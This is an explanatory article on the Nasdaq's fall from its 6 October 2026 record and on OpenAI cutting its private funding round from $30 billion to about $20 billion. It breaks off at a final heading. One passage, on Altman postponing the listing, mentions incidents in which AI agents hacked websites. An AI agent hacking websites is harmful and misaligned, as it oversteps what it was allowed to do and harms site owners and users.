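# The October 2026 Nasdaq decline and the shrinking of OpenAI's funding round

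## AI shares, private funding rounds and the state of markets in early October 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange in New York, closed at a record 27,599.79 points on 6 October 2026. It then fell for three straight weeks and closed on 30 October, the month's last trading day, 7.8% below that record. The same day, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion. Both events bear on whether the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) had become a bubble, but they happened in very different markets. Share prices on an exchange move every second, while a private company gets a new price only when it strikes a deal with investors.

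### The two Nasdaq indexes

News reports cite two indexes with similar names, and "the Nasdaq" alone usually means the Composite. Under the exchange operator's rules (Nasdaq, 2025), the Composite includes every common-type stock that trades only on the Nasdaq exchange, whatever the company's size, industry or country. Each company's weight depends on its market value, which is its share price times all its shares outstanding.

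The Nasdaq-100 is narrower than the Composite, covering 100 of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, and it weights them differently. Since May 2026 it has counted each company at its full listed value or at three times the value of its freely traded shares, whichever is less, according to the fund manager Invesco's *An evolving index for an evolving market*. In Invesco's example, a company worth $1 trillion with only 6% of its shares freely traded counts as if it were worth $180 billion. The Composite would count it at the full $1 trillion. Because of such differences, the two indexes rarely move by exactly the same percentage. On 6 October the Composite rose 0.45% and the Nasdaq-100 rose 0.48% to 31,224.47, according to trend's *US-Börsen schließen fester* (2026). The gap can grow over several weeks, so a fall in one index is a poor check on a reported fall in the other.

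The Nasdaq Composite is weighted by market value, so a few companies make up most of it. According to its fact sheet for 30 June (Nasdaq, 2026), Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, accounted for 10.59% of the index, Apple for 9.29%, Alphabet for 8.76% across two share classes, Microsoft for 6.06% and Amazon for 5.61%. The ten largest entries made up 53.3% of an index with more than 3,300 securities. If Nvidia's shares fall 10% and nothing else moves, the index drops by about 1.1%. The 902 health-care securities in the Composite would all have to fall by about 21% to lower it by the same amount. Technology as a whole accounted for 63.5% of the index. Several of the largest members sell AI chips or rent out the computers that contain them, though others, such as Apple and Tesla, are not mainly AI companies.

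A stock index is in a correction when it has fallen at least 10% from a recent high. For the Nasdaq, measured from its close on 6 October, that meant closing below about 24,840 points. A bubble is a period in which prices rise well above what the assets' future earnings can justify because buyers expect to resell at a higher price. Index prices are enough to identify a correction, but identifying a bubble requires judging future earnings, so two careful investors can disagree about it for years. Corrections can happen without a bubble, and several can occur before a bubble ends.

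### Who pays for AI data centers

Training and running AI models takes data centers full of specialized chips, and two groups pay most of the cost. One is the hyperscalers, the few companies that build and rent out computing on the largest scale, such as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. They pay for data centers with borrowed money and with cash from their large older businesses in advertising, retail and software.

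AI developers such as OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rent much of their computing, which they pay for with revenue from customers and money from investors. In March, OpenAI (2026) put its revenue at $2 billion a month, but Fortune (2026) had noted in January that the company did not expect to make a profit until 2030. Investors had put a total of more than $180 billion into OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026).

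The usual measure of the building effort is capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips. Accountants spread that cost over the years the asset is in use, so a hyperscaler can report a healthy profit in a year when it spent more cash than it took in. Free cash flow includes the full spending in the year it happens, because it is the cash generated by operations minus capital expenditure. When it turns negative, the company has to draw on its savings, borrow or sell shares. A company that borrows pays the yield on government bonds of the same length plus a credit spread, an extra amount for the risk that it might not repay. Its borrowing costs can therefore rise when government yields rise, even if lenders trust it as much as before.

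The two groups also depend on each other. OpenAI names Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google among its cloud suppliers and says that most of its computing runs on Nvidia chips. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft are also investors in OpenAI. Some of the money OpenAI raises therefore becomes revenue for companies near the top of the Nasdaq, including a few that supplied the money.

### How a private funding round works

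A private company raises money by selling newly created shares to investors at a negotiated price. Suppose a hypothetical company, Fernhill, has 9 million shares and a target of raising $10 million. Fernhill and its investors agree that the company is worth $90 million before the new money arrives, which is called the pre-money valuation. Each share therefore costs $10, and the investors get 1 million new shares. With their cash, the company is worth $100 million, its post-money valuation, and the new investors own 10% of it.

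The money seldom arrives all at once. Investors first make commitments, which are promises to invest a stated sum. If Fernhill collects $7 million in commitments, it can hold a first close, at which those investors sign and pay while the round stays open for the remaining $3 million.

If no one invests the rest, Fernhill can lower its target to $7 million. The share price stays at $10, and the company has less to spend. If it expects a shortfall before anyone has signed, it can lower its price instead. At a pre-money valuation of $70 million, the same $10 million buys 12.5% of the company, leaving the existing owners with a smaller share. Either cut is a sign that investors want less than the company had hoped to sell them.

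Now suppose the original deal went through in full, and a year later Fernhill can find buyers only at a pre-money valuation of $80 million. Its 10 million shares now sell for $8 each. This is a down round, a round at a lower valuation than the one before. Companies dread down rounds because employees who took part of their pay in shares become poorer and earlier investors have to write down their holdings. A company that accepts a lower valuation than it first asked for has not had a down round, as long as the new valuation is higher than that of its last completed round.

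### OpenAI's $122 billion and its postponed listing

OpenAI closed its last round before the autumn on 31 March 2026, announcing $122 billion in "committed capital" at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists earlier post-money valuations of $157 billion in October 2024 and $300 billion in March 2025. Subtracting the new money from the $852 billion gives a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which many later articles quote as OpenAI's last valuation. Using that figure overstates the increase to any later price. The $852 billion valuation is the benchmark for judging whether a new round is a down round, and OpenAI's reduced asking price of $1.25 trillion in the autumn was still far above it.

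Three companies promised $110 billion of the $122 billion round: Amazon $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, $30 billion each. But $35 billion of Amazon's share, nearly 29% of the round, was conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported.

OpenAI had been preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a public exchange. Anthropic was preparing for one too. It closed a $65 billion round on 28 May at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, and filed confidential listing papers with the US securities regulator on 1 June, according to the research firm PitchBook (2026). OpenAI filed its own papers on 8 June. About two weeks later, its advisers said it could list in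 2026 at less than $1 trillion or wait until 2027 and try for the full amount, according to a July analysis by PitchBook (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told them that any valuation below $1 trillion was a "nonstarter", according to Quartz (2026), citing The New York Times.

Altman publicly ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview with Fortune on 11 September, but gave a different reason. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given "everything happening with safety". That week an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, after a string of incidents in which AI agents had hacked websites. Headlines reported a delay to 2027, though Altman said only "not 2026". Garfinkle took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether apocalyptic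 worries about the future were easier to discuss than concerns about the present. The June reports give some grounds for that suspicion, since they said OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay because of price. Ma adds that the advisers had also recently seen SpaceX raise $85 billion in its own IPO, and its shares jump and then tumble.

The delay closed off the stock market as a source of cash for 2026 and left one of the two triggers for Amazon's $35 billion out of reach for the time being. Private investors were still keen. Within days of the interview, news came out that some had approached OpenAI about another round at a $1.2 trillion valuation, while the company thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*).

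### Oil, inflation and interest rates

The wider economy was growing in early October, but prices were rising too fast. A war with Iran had begun in late February and disrupted oil and gas supplies. Brent crude, the international benchmark, stood at $100 a barrel on 7 October. US consumer prices had risen 3.4% in the year to August, the latest figure available when the Nasdaq set its record. The September figure, published on 14 October, was 3.7%. Fuel was the main cause, but PBS News' *Inflation worsened last month to 3.7% as midterm elections near* (2026) reports that spending on data centers had also pushed up the prices of computer chips and the electronics that use them. Excluding food and energy, inflation in September was 2.6%.

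The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for 2% inflation. On 16 September the Federal Reserve (2026) announced a unanimous vote to raise its short-term interest rate. Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026) reported that the increase, a quarter of a percentage point to a range of 3.75% to 4%, was the first since July 2023. Fed officials also slightly raised their forecast for economic growth in 2026, to 2.3%, and lowered the one for unemployment to 4.1%, so they were not forecasting a recession.

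Long-term interest rates had climbed further, including the yield on ten-year Treasury notes, which is the annual return an investor gets for lending to the US government for a decade. Lenders use this yield as a guide when pricing mortgages and company loans, and a high yield on a safe bond makes investors less willing to pay a high price for shares. On 7 October the ten-year yield touched 5.361%, its highest since early 2002. That afternoon the Treasury sold $39 billion of new ten-year notes at 5.300%, the most it had paid at such an auction since November 2000, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Pays Highest Borrowing Costs Since 2000* (2026). Demand was good, and the yield eased afterwards.

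Inflation was one reason for the high yields. CP24's *Wall Street finishes its record-setting week with gains* (2026) also cites the government's heavy debts and signs of continuing growth. Jens Peter Sorensen, chief analyst at Danske Bank, pointed to the hyperscalers too, which were selling long-term bonds and competing with the Treasury for the same lenders. He saw a risk that ten-year yields would reach 6%.

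### The record of 6 October

Shares had climbed despite this, and on 6 October the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, set a record. Oil prices steadied and yields slipped a little that day, after the Group of Seven countries agreed to release emergency stocks of crude and diesel. Traders had also grown less worried that the Federal Reserve would raise rates again in October. Market prices implied a 19.4% chance of a rise, down from 50.9% a week earlier, according to *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (The Straits Times, 2026).

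Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, said that demand for computing was still running ahead of supply, and Nvidia's market value was close to $6 trillion. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) quotes Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the bank UBS, who kept a "strong conviction in the AI growth story" but warned that "the breadth of the rally has narrowed". The day's trading supported her warning. Almost as many Nasdaq shares fell (2,378) as rose (2,394), and while the index was at an all-time high, 61 of its members hit a one-year high and 182 hit a one-year low.

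Investors were also counting on strong profit growth. Companies were due to start reporting third-quarter results the following week, and analysts expected earnings to be 30.6% higher than a year before across the S&P 500 and 66.5% higher for technology companies.

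## How the Nasdaq fell between 6 and 30 October

The Nasdaq closed at 25,437.00 on 30 October, 2,163 points (7.8%) below its record of 6 October. The fall erased about half of the index's 2026 gain up to the record and left it 9.4% higher for the year. The index lost a total of 2,891 points on five of the 18 trading days after the record (14, 16, 22, 29 and 30 October) and gained about 730 over the other 13.

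### Three losing weeks

The index fell by about 1.4% in the two days after the record, then rose 0.6% on Friday 9 October. Altoona Mirror's *Street finishes record week with gains, others indecisive* (2026) called the week "record-setting". The three losing weeks began the following Monday. The table compares the Nasdaq's Friday closes with those of the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of 30 large companies, with changes from the previous Friday in brackets.

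| Friday | Nasdaq | S&P 500 | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 27,366 | 7,812 | 51,655 |
| 16 October | 26,140 (−4.5%) | 7,659 (−1.9%) | 52,002 (+0.7%) |
| 23 October | 25,955 (−0.7%) | 7,624 (−0.5%) | 52,215 (+0.4%) |
| 30 October | 25,437 (−2.0%) | 7,580 (−0.6%) | 51,770 (−0.9%) |

The Nasdaq fell 7.0% between the Friday closes of 9 and 30 October, and almost two thirds of that loss came in the first of the three weeks. The index was up 2.2% for the week by Wednesday of the second week and 2.3% by Wednesday of the third, but each gain was gone by that Friday. In the third week the index was still up 0.9% at Thursday's close, and the fall on 30 October turned that into a loss for the week.

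The Nasdaq changed little between the Wednesdays of mid and late October: it was at 26,693 on the 14th, 26,703 on the 21st and 26,550 on the 28th. It then fell from 3.8% below its record at the close on 28 October to 7.8% below two days later. "Three straight losing weeks" is accurate, but it makes the middle of the month sound worse than it was and doesn't show how abruptly the index fell at the end.

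### The falls of 14, 16 and 22 October

The Nasdaq's first large fall, of 1.9% on 14 October, was clearly triggered by the government's report that morning that inflation had risen again in September. Investors concluded that the Federal Reserve was more likely to raise interest rates again. More expensive borrowing could slow the building of data centers, and AI shares pulled the market down the most that day, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). The Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, also fell 1.9%, which suggests that investors were worried about interest rates in general as well as about AI.

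Shares fell again early on Thursday but then recovered. The Nasdaq closed 0.1% higher, and the Dow had its highest close in a month, according to dpa-AFX's *Dow Jumps To Highest Closing Level In A Month* (2026).

The recovery lasted one day before the Nasdaq dropped 2.1% on Friday 16 October. Chipmakers led the decline, with Intel losing 5.8% and Micron, which makes memory chips, losing 5.6%. According to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026), stocks fell because "worries deepened" about how long the rush to build for AI would last. Both the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 had their worst week since June.

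Six days later, on 22 October, the Nasdaq lost 694 points, or 2.6%, its largest one-day drop since June. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) attributed the drop to fear that high interest rates threatened the AI boom, and The Straits Times' *Wall Street closes lower to end rocky week* (2026) likewise cited concern about the cost of financing AI investment.

The explanation for 14 October is more credible than those for 16 and 22 October. Wire reporters have to give a reason for a market move within minutes of the close. On 14 October they could cite news that was published at a known time and could plausibly have affected share prices. For 16 and 22 October they mostly cited investors' mood. They may have been right, but saying that "worries deepened" is close to restating that prices fell.

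### Alphabet and Intel

The last week of October was the busiest of the earnings season, with about a third of the companies in the S&P 500 due to report. Shares rose strongly on Monday and Tuesday. On Wednesday 28 October the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged and shares rose a little more, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Close Modestly Higher Following Fed Announcement* (2026).

Alphabet, the owner of Google, published its results that evening. Revenue had risen 25% in a year, but analysts had expected more, and heavy spending on AI had pushed free cash flow further below zero. On Thursday Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6%, and the Nasdaq fell 1.4% to 26,184.72. If Alphabet's weight in the index was still about what it had been in June, the company accounted for roughly 1.1 percentage points of the index's fall.

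Other companies also fell sharply on Thursday. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026) lists falls of about 27% for the software company ServiceNow, 13% for the chip designer Marvell and more than 9% for the heavy-machinery maker Caterpillar. Investors still distinguished between AI companies. Microsoft slipped only slightly after reporting strong growth in its cloud business, and KLA, whose equipment chipmakers use, rose 5.5%.

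Amazon and Intel reported earnings after the close on Thursday 29 October. Intel forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, down from $16.5 billion in the third quarter and below the $17.3 billion analysts had expected, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls Another 747 Points as Intel Is Way Outside*. On Friday, Intel's shares fell 28.6%. AMD, which had not reported results, fell 10.9%, and Nvidia fell 4.2%. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 7.2% that day and ended October down 15.4%. Amazon, whose profit had also disappointed, fell only 1.4%.

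The Nasdaq lost 2.9% that day, and this time no single large company caused most of the fall. Based on the June weights, the five largest companies (Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon) account for only about 0.9 points of the 2.9, and Nvidia for half of that. The rest must have come from companies with smaller weights, with Intel and AMD among the likeliest contributors.

Intel's fall is poor evidence of worry about AI, though. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, blamed the weak forecast on the PC market, and management said on the same call that data center demand exceeded what the company could supply (Ehsan, *The Nasdaq 100 Briefly Fell Into a Correction*, 2026). Intel's shares had also been falling for months. Prices in MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026) imply that they lost about 35% between their June record and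 the day before the forecast. A bad quarter for PCs would have hurt Intel in any month. The fall in AMD and Nvidia looks more like a judgment on AI, since neither had warned of weak results.

News also broke on Friday that hackers, probably North Korean, had stolen more than $6 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Coinbase, a rival exchange, fell 10.6%, and Strategy, which holds a large amount of bitcoin, fell 7.8%, according to Associated Press' *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026). Both companies had reported better profits than analysts expected.

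### How concentrated the fall was

On 22 October, when the Nasdaq fell 2.6%, most US shares rose. The Dow gained 12 points and the Russell 2000 rose 0.1%. On 29 October, the day Alphabet crashed, four out of five companies in the S&P 500 went up, and the index would have risen without Alphabet, according to the Associated Press's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). The drugmaker Eli Lilly gained 6.6% and Mastercard 4.2%. Even on 30 October, the worst day of the month, almost as many S&P 500 companies rose as fell. ExxonMobil gained 2.2% and the Oreo maker Mondelez 3.9%.

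Investors sold AI shares and, on the same days, bought shares in oil companies, drugmakers and biscuit makers, whereas in a general panic they sell nearly everything.

The first week, which had the largest loss, fits this pattern less well. The Russell 2000 fell 3.0% between 9 and 16 October, more than the S&P 500, although few of its companies have much to do with data centers. Small-company stocks then rose 2.3% in the first four days of the second week while the Nasdaq kept falling. The selling seems to have been broad at first, when the news was about inflation, and to have narrowed later.

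The pattern reversed for a day on 23 October. Technology shares in the S&P 500 rose 0.35%, while most other sectors fell and the Dow lost 1.2%. On the Nasdaq exchange, about eleven shares fell for every seven that rose; 334 hit their lowest price in a year and 74 hit their highest. Lows had also outnumbered highs on the day of the record. The largest companies determined how the index moved, but many small Nasdaq companies were also doing badly, and had been since before the fall began.

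### The S&P 500 and the Dow

Between 6 and 30 October the S&P 500 fell 3.1%, well under half the Nasdaq's decline. The Dow rose 0.5%, and its only unusual moves in October were falls on two Fridays near the end of the month.

The S&P 500 holds most of the same technology giants, but spreads its weight over many more banks, oil companies and manufacturers. The Dow weights its 30 members by share price instead of market value, so Nvidia's size gives it no extra influence there. The Dow also had smaller gains to give up because it had missed much of the earlier rally, which partly reversed in October. It was already about 5% below its August peak when the other two indexes set their records, according to The Straits Times.

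### Which index was in a correction

The Nasdaq-100 entered a correction on 2 November, when it first closed more than 10% below its record. On 30 October, the previous trading day, it fell as low as 28,093.24, 10.0% below the record, but closed at 28,384.85, 9.1% below. The usual test uses closing prices, so the index was not yet in a correction that day, as Ehsan explained. Some headlines at the end of October said that the Nasdaq had already fallen into one, which was slightly early even for the Nasdaq-100, the index they were referring to.

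The Composite was further from the threshold and would have had to fall another 2.3% from its close on 30 October to reach it. The Nasdaq-100 fell more because it lacks the smaller companies and financial firms that limited the Composite's fall. On 30 October alone, the Nasdaq-100 lost 3.5% and the Composite 2.9%.

The Nasdaq-100 had already fallen by a similar amount twice in 2026, bottoming out 12% below its previous high in the spring and 11% below in late July. Both times it went on to set new records. A fall of this size was therefore ordinary for the index that year, though the two recoveries don't guarantee a third.

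### "Worst day since" and other claims to check

The Nasdaq fell 2.9% on 30 October. Kiplinger mistakenly called this its "steepest single-day decline since March 2025"; the index lost almost 6% on each of two successive days in early April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The Associated Press reported that the S&P 500 had its worst day since June 2026, and no source in the record contradicts this.

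The Associated Press described Alphabet's fall in several ways. A headline on 29 October called it the worst day in over 20 years, while the article underneath called it the worst since the shares began trading. The next day's report called it the worst on record. The last two descriptions agree, and the headline is a looser version that doesn't rule out a worse day earlier.

Other discrepancies arise because figures were taken at different times of day. At 2:15 p.m. on 30 October, Associated Press' *The sell-off for tech stocks deepens* (2026) reported the Nasdaq down 3.4%, Nvidia down 5.3% and Intel down 30.9%, close to the worst day in Intel's history. By the close, the losses had narrowed to 2.9%, 4.2% and 28.6%, and it was Intel's worst day since 1974. Stories with the afternoon figures stayed online, so published reports give the Nasdaq's fall that day as both 3.5% and 2.9%.

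The VIX, a measure of how widely investors expect the S&P 500 to swing, reached 23.93 during the session and closed at 19.41. Ehsan took this fall as a sign that forced selling had eased by the close. The VIX does not measure who was selling or why, so "forced" is a guess, but the late recovery shows that buyers did turn up before the weekend.

### Asian markets and the $2 trillion estimate

South Korea's main index, the Kospi, which is heavily weighted toward technology companies, fell 3.5% on 30 October. The Associated Press blamed worries about AI. Japan's Nikkei 225 lost 2.1% after the Bank of Japan kept interest rates steady, while Hong Kong's Hang Seng rose 1.5%. Asian exchanges close before New York opens, so investors in Seoul were reacting to Alphabet's crash and the results that Amazon and Intel had published overnight, not to the Nasdaq's fall later that day. Earlier in the month,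 too, other markets had not always fallen with the Nasdaq. Asian and European markets closed higher on 16 October, when the Nasdaq dropped 2.1%, though the sell-off of 22 October pulled down markets around the world.

The most widely quoted estimate of the losses came from the Guardian. It put them at nearly $1 trillion for Nasdaq-listed shares over the last week of October and about $2 trillion since the start of the month, according to EconoTimes' *AI Spending Concerns Push U.S. Tech Stocks Lower After Earnings Reports* (2026). The article's index figures date from 3:05 p.m. on 30 October, so the estimate probably also predates the close.

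A rough check supports the weekly number. Nvidia and Apple together made up 19.9% of the Nasdaq at the end of June, and on 30 October they were worth $9.97 trillion. If their combined share had not changed much, the whole index was worth about $50 trillion, and a 2.0% loss was about $1 trillion. By the same method, the fall from the record on 6 October was a little over $4 trillion. The Guardian counted from 1 October, before the index peaked, which explains at least part of the difference between its figure and this estimate.

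These sums are changes in the value of shares at their latest price, so they do not mean that investors withdrew or spent $4 trillion. Nvidia alone accounted for a large share of the change. It was worth close to $6 trillion on the day of the record and $4.94 trillion on 30 October, when Apple, at $5.03 trillion, overtook it as the world's most valuable company.

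## How OpenAI's round shrank from September to December

While the Nasdaq was falling, OpenAI was trying to sell new shares to private investors, and it had to keep lowering its terms. In late September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it wanted about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and in early December it still had not raised that much. OpenAI has not published the terms, so nearly all of these numbers come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

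### The valuation fell first

The Financial Times first reported the investors' approach, at about $1.2 trillion, on 15 September. A day later, The New York Times reported OpenAI's own figure of at least $1.5 trillion, which the company based on growing demand for its coding tool Codex and the strength of its latest models. The newspaper's sources stressed that OpenAI had not decided anything. Dina also cites a Bloomberg source who said the money could let OpenAI delay its stock market listing by one or two quarters.

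On 29 September, Bloomberg reported a definite target of $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*). Most later articles measure the cuts from these terms, but two investors who spoke to Reuters in November measured the fall in valuation from $1.5 trillion. Both starting points are defensible, since OpenAI first hoped for $1.5 trillion and $1.4 trillion was the figure attached to a specific sum.

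CNBC reported on 22 October that the valuation was now $1.25 trillion. The Financial Times had the same figure and described it as a $150 billion cut (Young, 2026, *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback*). CNBC's sources called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing. OpenAI hoped to have signatures by the end of the following week but had not yet settled the round's size (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round to tide it over*).

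The Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026) gives the original target as at least $30 billion. The target was already softening by 22 October, when CNBC reported it as up to $30 billion.

### The target fell a week later

Investors had until Friday 30 October to commit. That day the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had lowered its target to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments during the sell-off in AI shares. According to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026), the first close would probably bring in less than the new target. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that OpenAI had raised less than half of the original $30 billion.

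CNBC confirmed the lower target on Saturday. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI had so far secured about $11 billion, a little over half of the widely quoted $20 billion target. It also cited a person familiar with the deal who said the round was still open and its terms could change.

Investors wired $11 billion to OpenAI on 6 November, a week after the deadline, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to a Bloomberg report that day cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). A separate source gave Reuters the $11 billion figure. The payment matched the sum reported at the deadline, so there is no sign that investors who had committed by then backed out.

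On 12 November CNBC reported that OpenAI had raised $15 billion, according to a post on X reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). But on 1 December the Financial Times still put the amount at about $11 billion. It described that sum as the first close, so the other $4 billion may have come in afterwards, or CNBC may have counted money promised as well as money received. The higher figure is 75% of OpenAI's reduced target, and the lower one is 55%.

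The Financial Times reported in December, citing six people familiar with the fundraising, that OpenAI was struggling to fill the round and had given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). From ChatGPT's release in 2022 until this round, OpenAI had usually had little trouble raising more than it aimed for, as *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) points out.

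No final close had been reported by 4 December, when Pejic (2026) still called $1.25 trillion a "target" in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*.

### Who was investing

Investors from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), including MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, led the round. They made the first approach in September, according to Wheatley, and the Financial Times expected them to be the largest backers. CNBC named Coatue, a US investment firm, as co-leader. The Financial Times reported that the venture capital firms Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz also planned to invest. Two investors told Reuters that SoftBank and MGX had taken part in the $11 billion (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). Nobody has reported how much any single investor paid.

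MGX, Coatue, SoftBank, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz appear in the list of backers OpenAI published for its March round, but Founders Fund does not. Existing shareholders know the company well, but they have a reason to support a high valuation, because it raises the value of their existing shares. Their willingness to invest at a $1.25 trillion valuation is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI is worth than the same price from new investors would be.

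A comparison with the $122 billion round in March overstates the drop in demand. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of that round, so all other investors together supplied about $12 billion. None of the reports that name backers of the autumn round mention Amazon or Nvidia. Without those two, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from financial investors, a Gulf state's fund and SoftBank, two and a half times the $12 billion supplied seven months earlier. It raised $11 billion to $15 billion, close to the March figure, but the comparison is rough because SoftBank's contribution to the autumn round is unknown.

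### The Gulf computing option

The Financial Times reported that the deal with the UAE investors would also give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. But CNBC, citing one person, described the arrangement as a commercial agreement that OpenAI was negotiating alongside the investment.

If the investors or their affiliates own the data centers, they could earn rent from OpenAI as well as a return on its shares, and might accept a higher share price. The $1.25 trillion valuation would then partly reflect the value of winning a large customer. OpenAI told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The size of the option, the rent and the owner of the data centers are not public, so it is impossible to say how much the lease affected the price.

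### The sale to wealthy individuals

OpenAI planned to sell shares to wealthy individuals after the main investors committed, at the same $1.25 trillion valuation. HedgeCo.Net reports that OpenAI also wanted commitments from family offices, the firms that manage rich families' money. In March, OpenAI had raised more than $3 billion in its first sale of shares to individuals through banks.

Individuals had supplied $3 billion in March, and raising the same amount again would not have filled the gap. OpenAI needed another $9 billion if it had $11 billion in hand, or $5 billion if it had $15 billion. In an early sign of weak demand, one adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had expressed interest. That is only one adviser's client list, and there are no published figures on how the sale went.

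### How large the price cut was

A fall from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion is a cut of 10.7%, usually rounded to 11%. The comparison is valid only if both figures are pre-money or both are post-money, and reports conflict on the $1.25 trillion. According to *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, CNBC's figure excludes the new money, which makes it pre-money. HedgeCo.Net says the Financial Times gave the same figure as post-money. Rao's summary of the Bloomberg report doesn't say which kind of valuation the $1.4 trillion was.

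The rounds are best compared by share price, which depends on the pre-money valuation. If the $1.4 trillion figure was pre-money and the $1.25 trillion figure was post-money, subtracting the $20 billion of new money from the second gives a pre-money valuation of $1.23 trillion, 12.1% below the first. A share that would have cost $100 on the September terms would then cost $87.86. The table shows all four combinations of pre-money and post-money figures, assuming a $30 billion round in September and a $20 billion round at the end of October.

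| The $1.4 trillion was | The $1.25 trillion was | Cut in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money | Pre-money | 10.7% |
| Post-money | Post-money | 10.2% |
| Pre-money | Post-money | 12.1% |
| Post-money | Pre-money | 8.8% |

The valuation most likely fell by about 11%. CNBC's report said its figure excluded the new money, and journalists often quote OpenAI's pre-money valuations, as The New York Times did when it put the company's previous valuation at $730 billion. The 12% figure would be right if OpenAI had first offered $1.4 trillion pre-money and later agreed to count the new money within the $1.25 trillion, which is possible, but no report describes such a concession. Whether each valuation is pre-money or post-money changes the result by only a few percentage points.

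The $1.25 trillion valuation was about 17% below the $1.5 trillion OpenAI had hoped for, but about 4% above the $1.2 trillion investors had proposed in September, though that proposal was only a figure from early talks. Investors had never been reported as offering $1.4 trillion, which weakens the idea that they drastically marked OpenAI down in October. The amount they were willing to invest clearly did fall short.

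### How much of the company was for sale

OpenAI was selling a very small stake under any version of the terms. That stake is the new money divided by the post-money valuation, so it depends slightly on whether the reported valuation is pre-money or post-money.

| Reported terms | Share sold if valuation is pre-money | Share sold if valuation is post-money |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September: $30 billion at $1.4 trillion | 2.10% | 2.14% |
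| 22 October: $30 billion at $1.25 trillion | 2.34% | 2.40% |
| 30 October: $20 billion at $1.25 trillion | 1.57% | 1.60% |

OpenAI received $11 billion on 6 November for just under 0.9% of the company, and $15 billion would buy about 1.2%. In March, OpenAI had agreed to sell 14.3%.

Because OpenAI was selling such a small stake, the lower valuation diluted existing shareholders only slightly more. Raising $20 billion meant selling 1.57% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, compared with 1.41% at $1.4 trillion. The difference of about 0.17 percentage points is worth roughly $2 billion at the lower valuation. The $150 billion cut in valuation did not itself reduce the cash OpenAI would receive, but the smaller fundraising target left it with $10 billion less to spend, a large sum for a company with an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter alone.

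A small sale also gives a less reliable price. A sale of 1% of a company shows what the most willing buyers will pay for that 1%, but not whether anyone would buy the other 99% at the same price.

### Why it was not a down round

The new price was well above that of the March round, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion post-money. The share price rose about 47% in seven months if the $1.25 trillion valuation was pre-money, or about 44% if it was post-money. Both figures assume that OpenAI issued no other shares in between. Any shares it gave to employees or used to buy startups would make the increase smaller. Measuring from the March round's $730 billion pre-money valuation would give a misleading 71%.

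OpenAI would have had to cut its price by nearly another third to turn the autumn deal into a down round. Pejic's "down-round trap" refers to a future stock market listing below $1.25 trillion. Two investors told the Financial Times that such a listing was possible unless the mood towards AI improved. It would leave autumn buyers with shares worth less than they paid, though buyers from the March round could still be ahead.

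### What OpenAI has said

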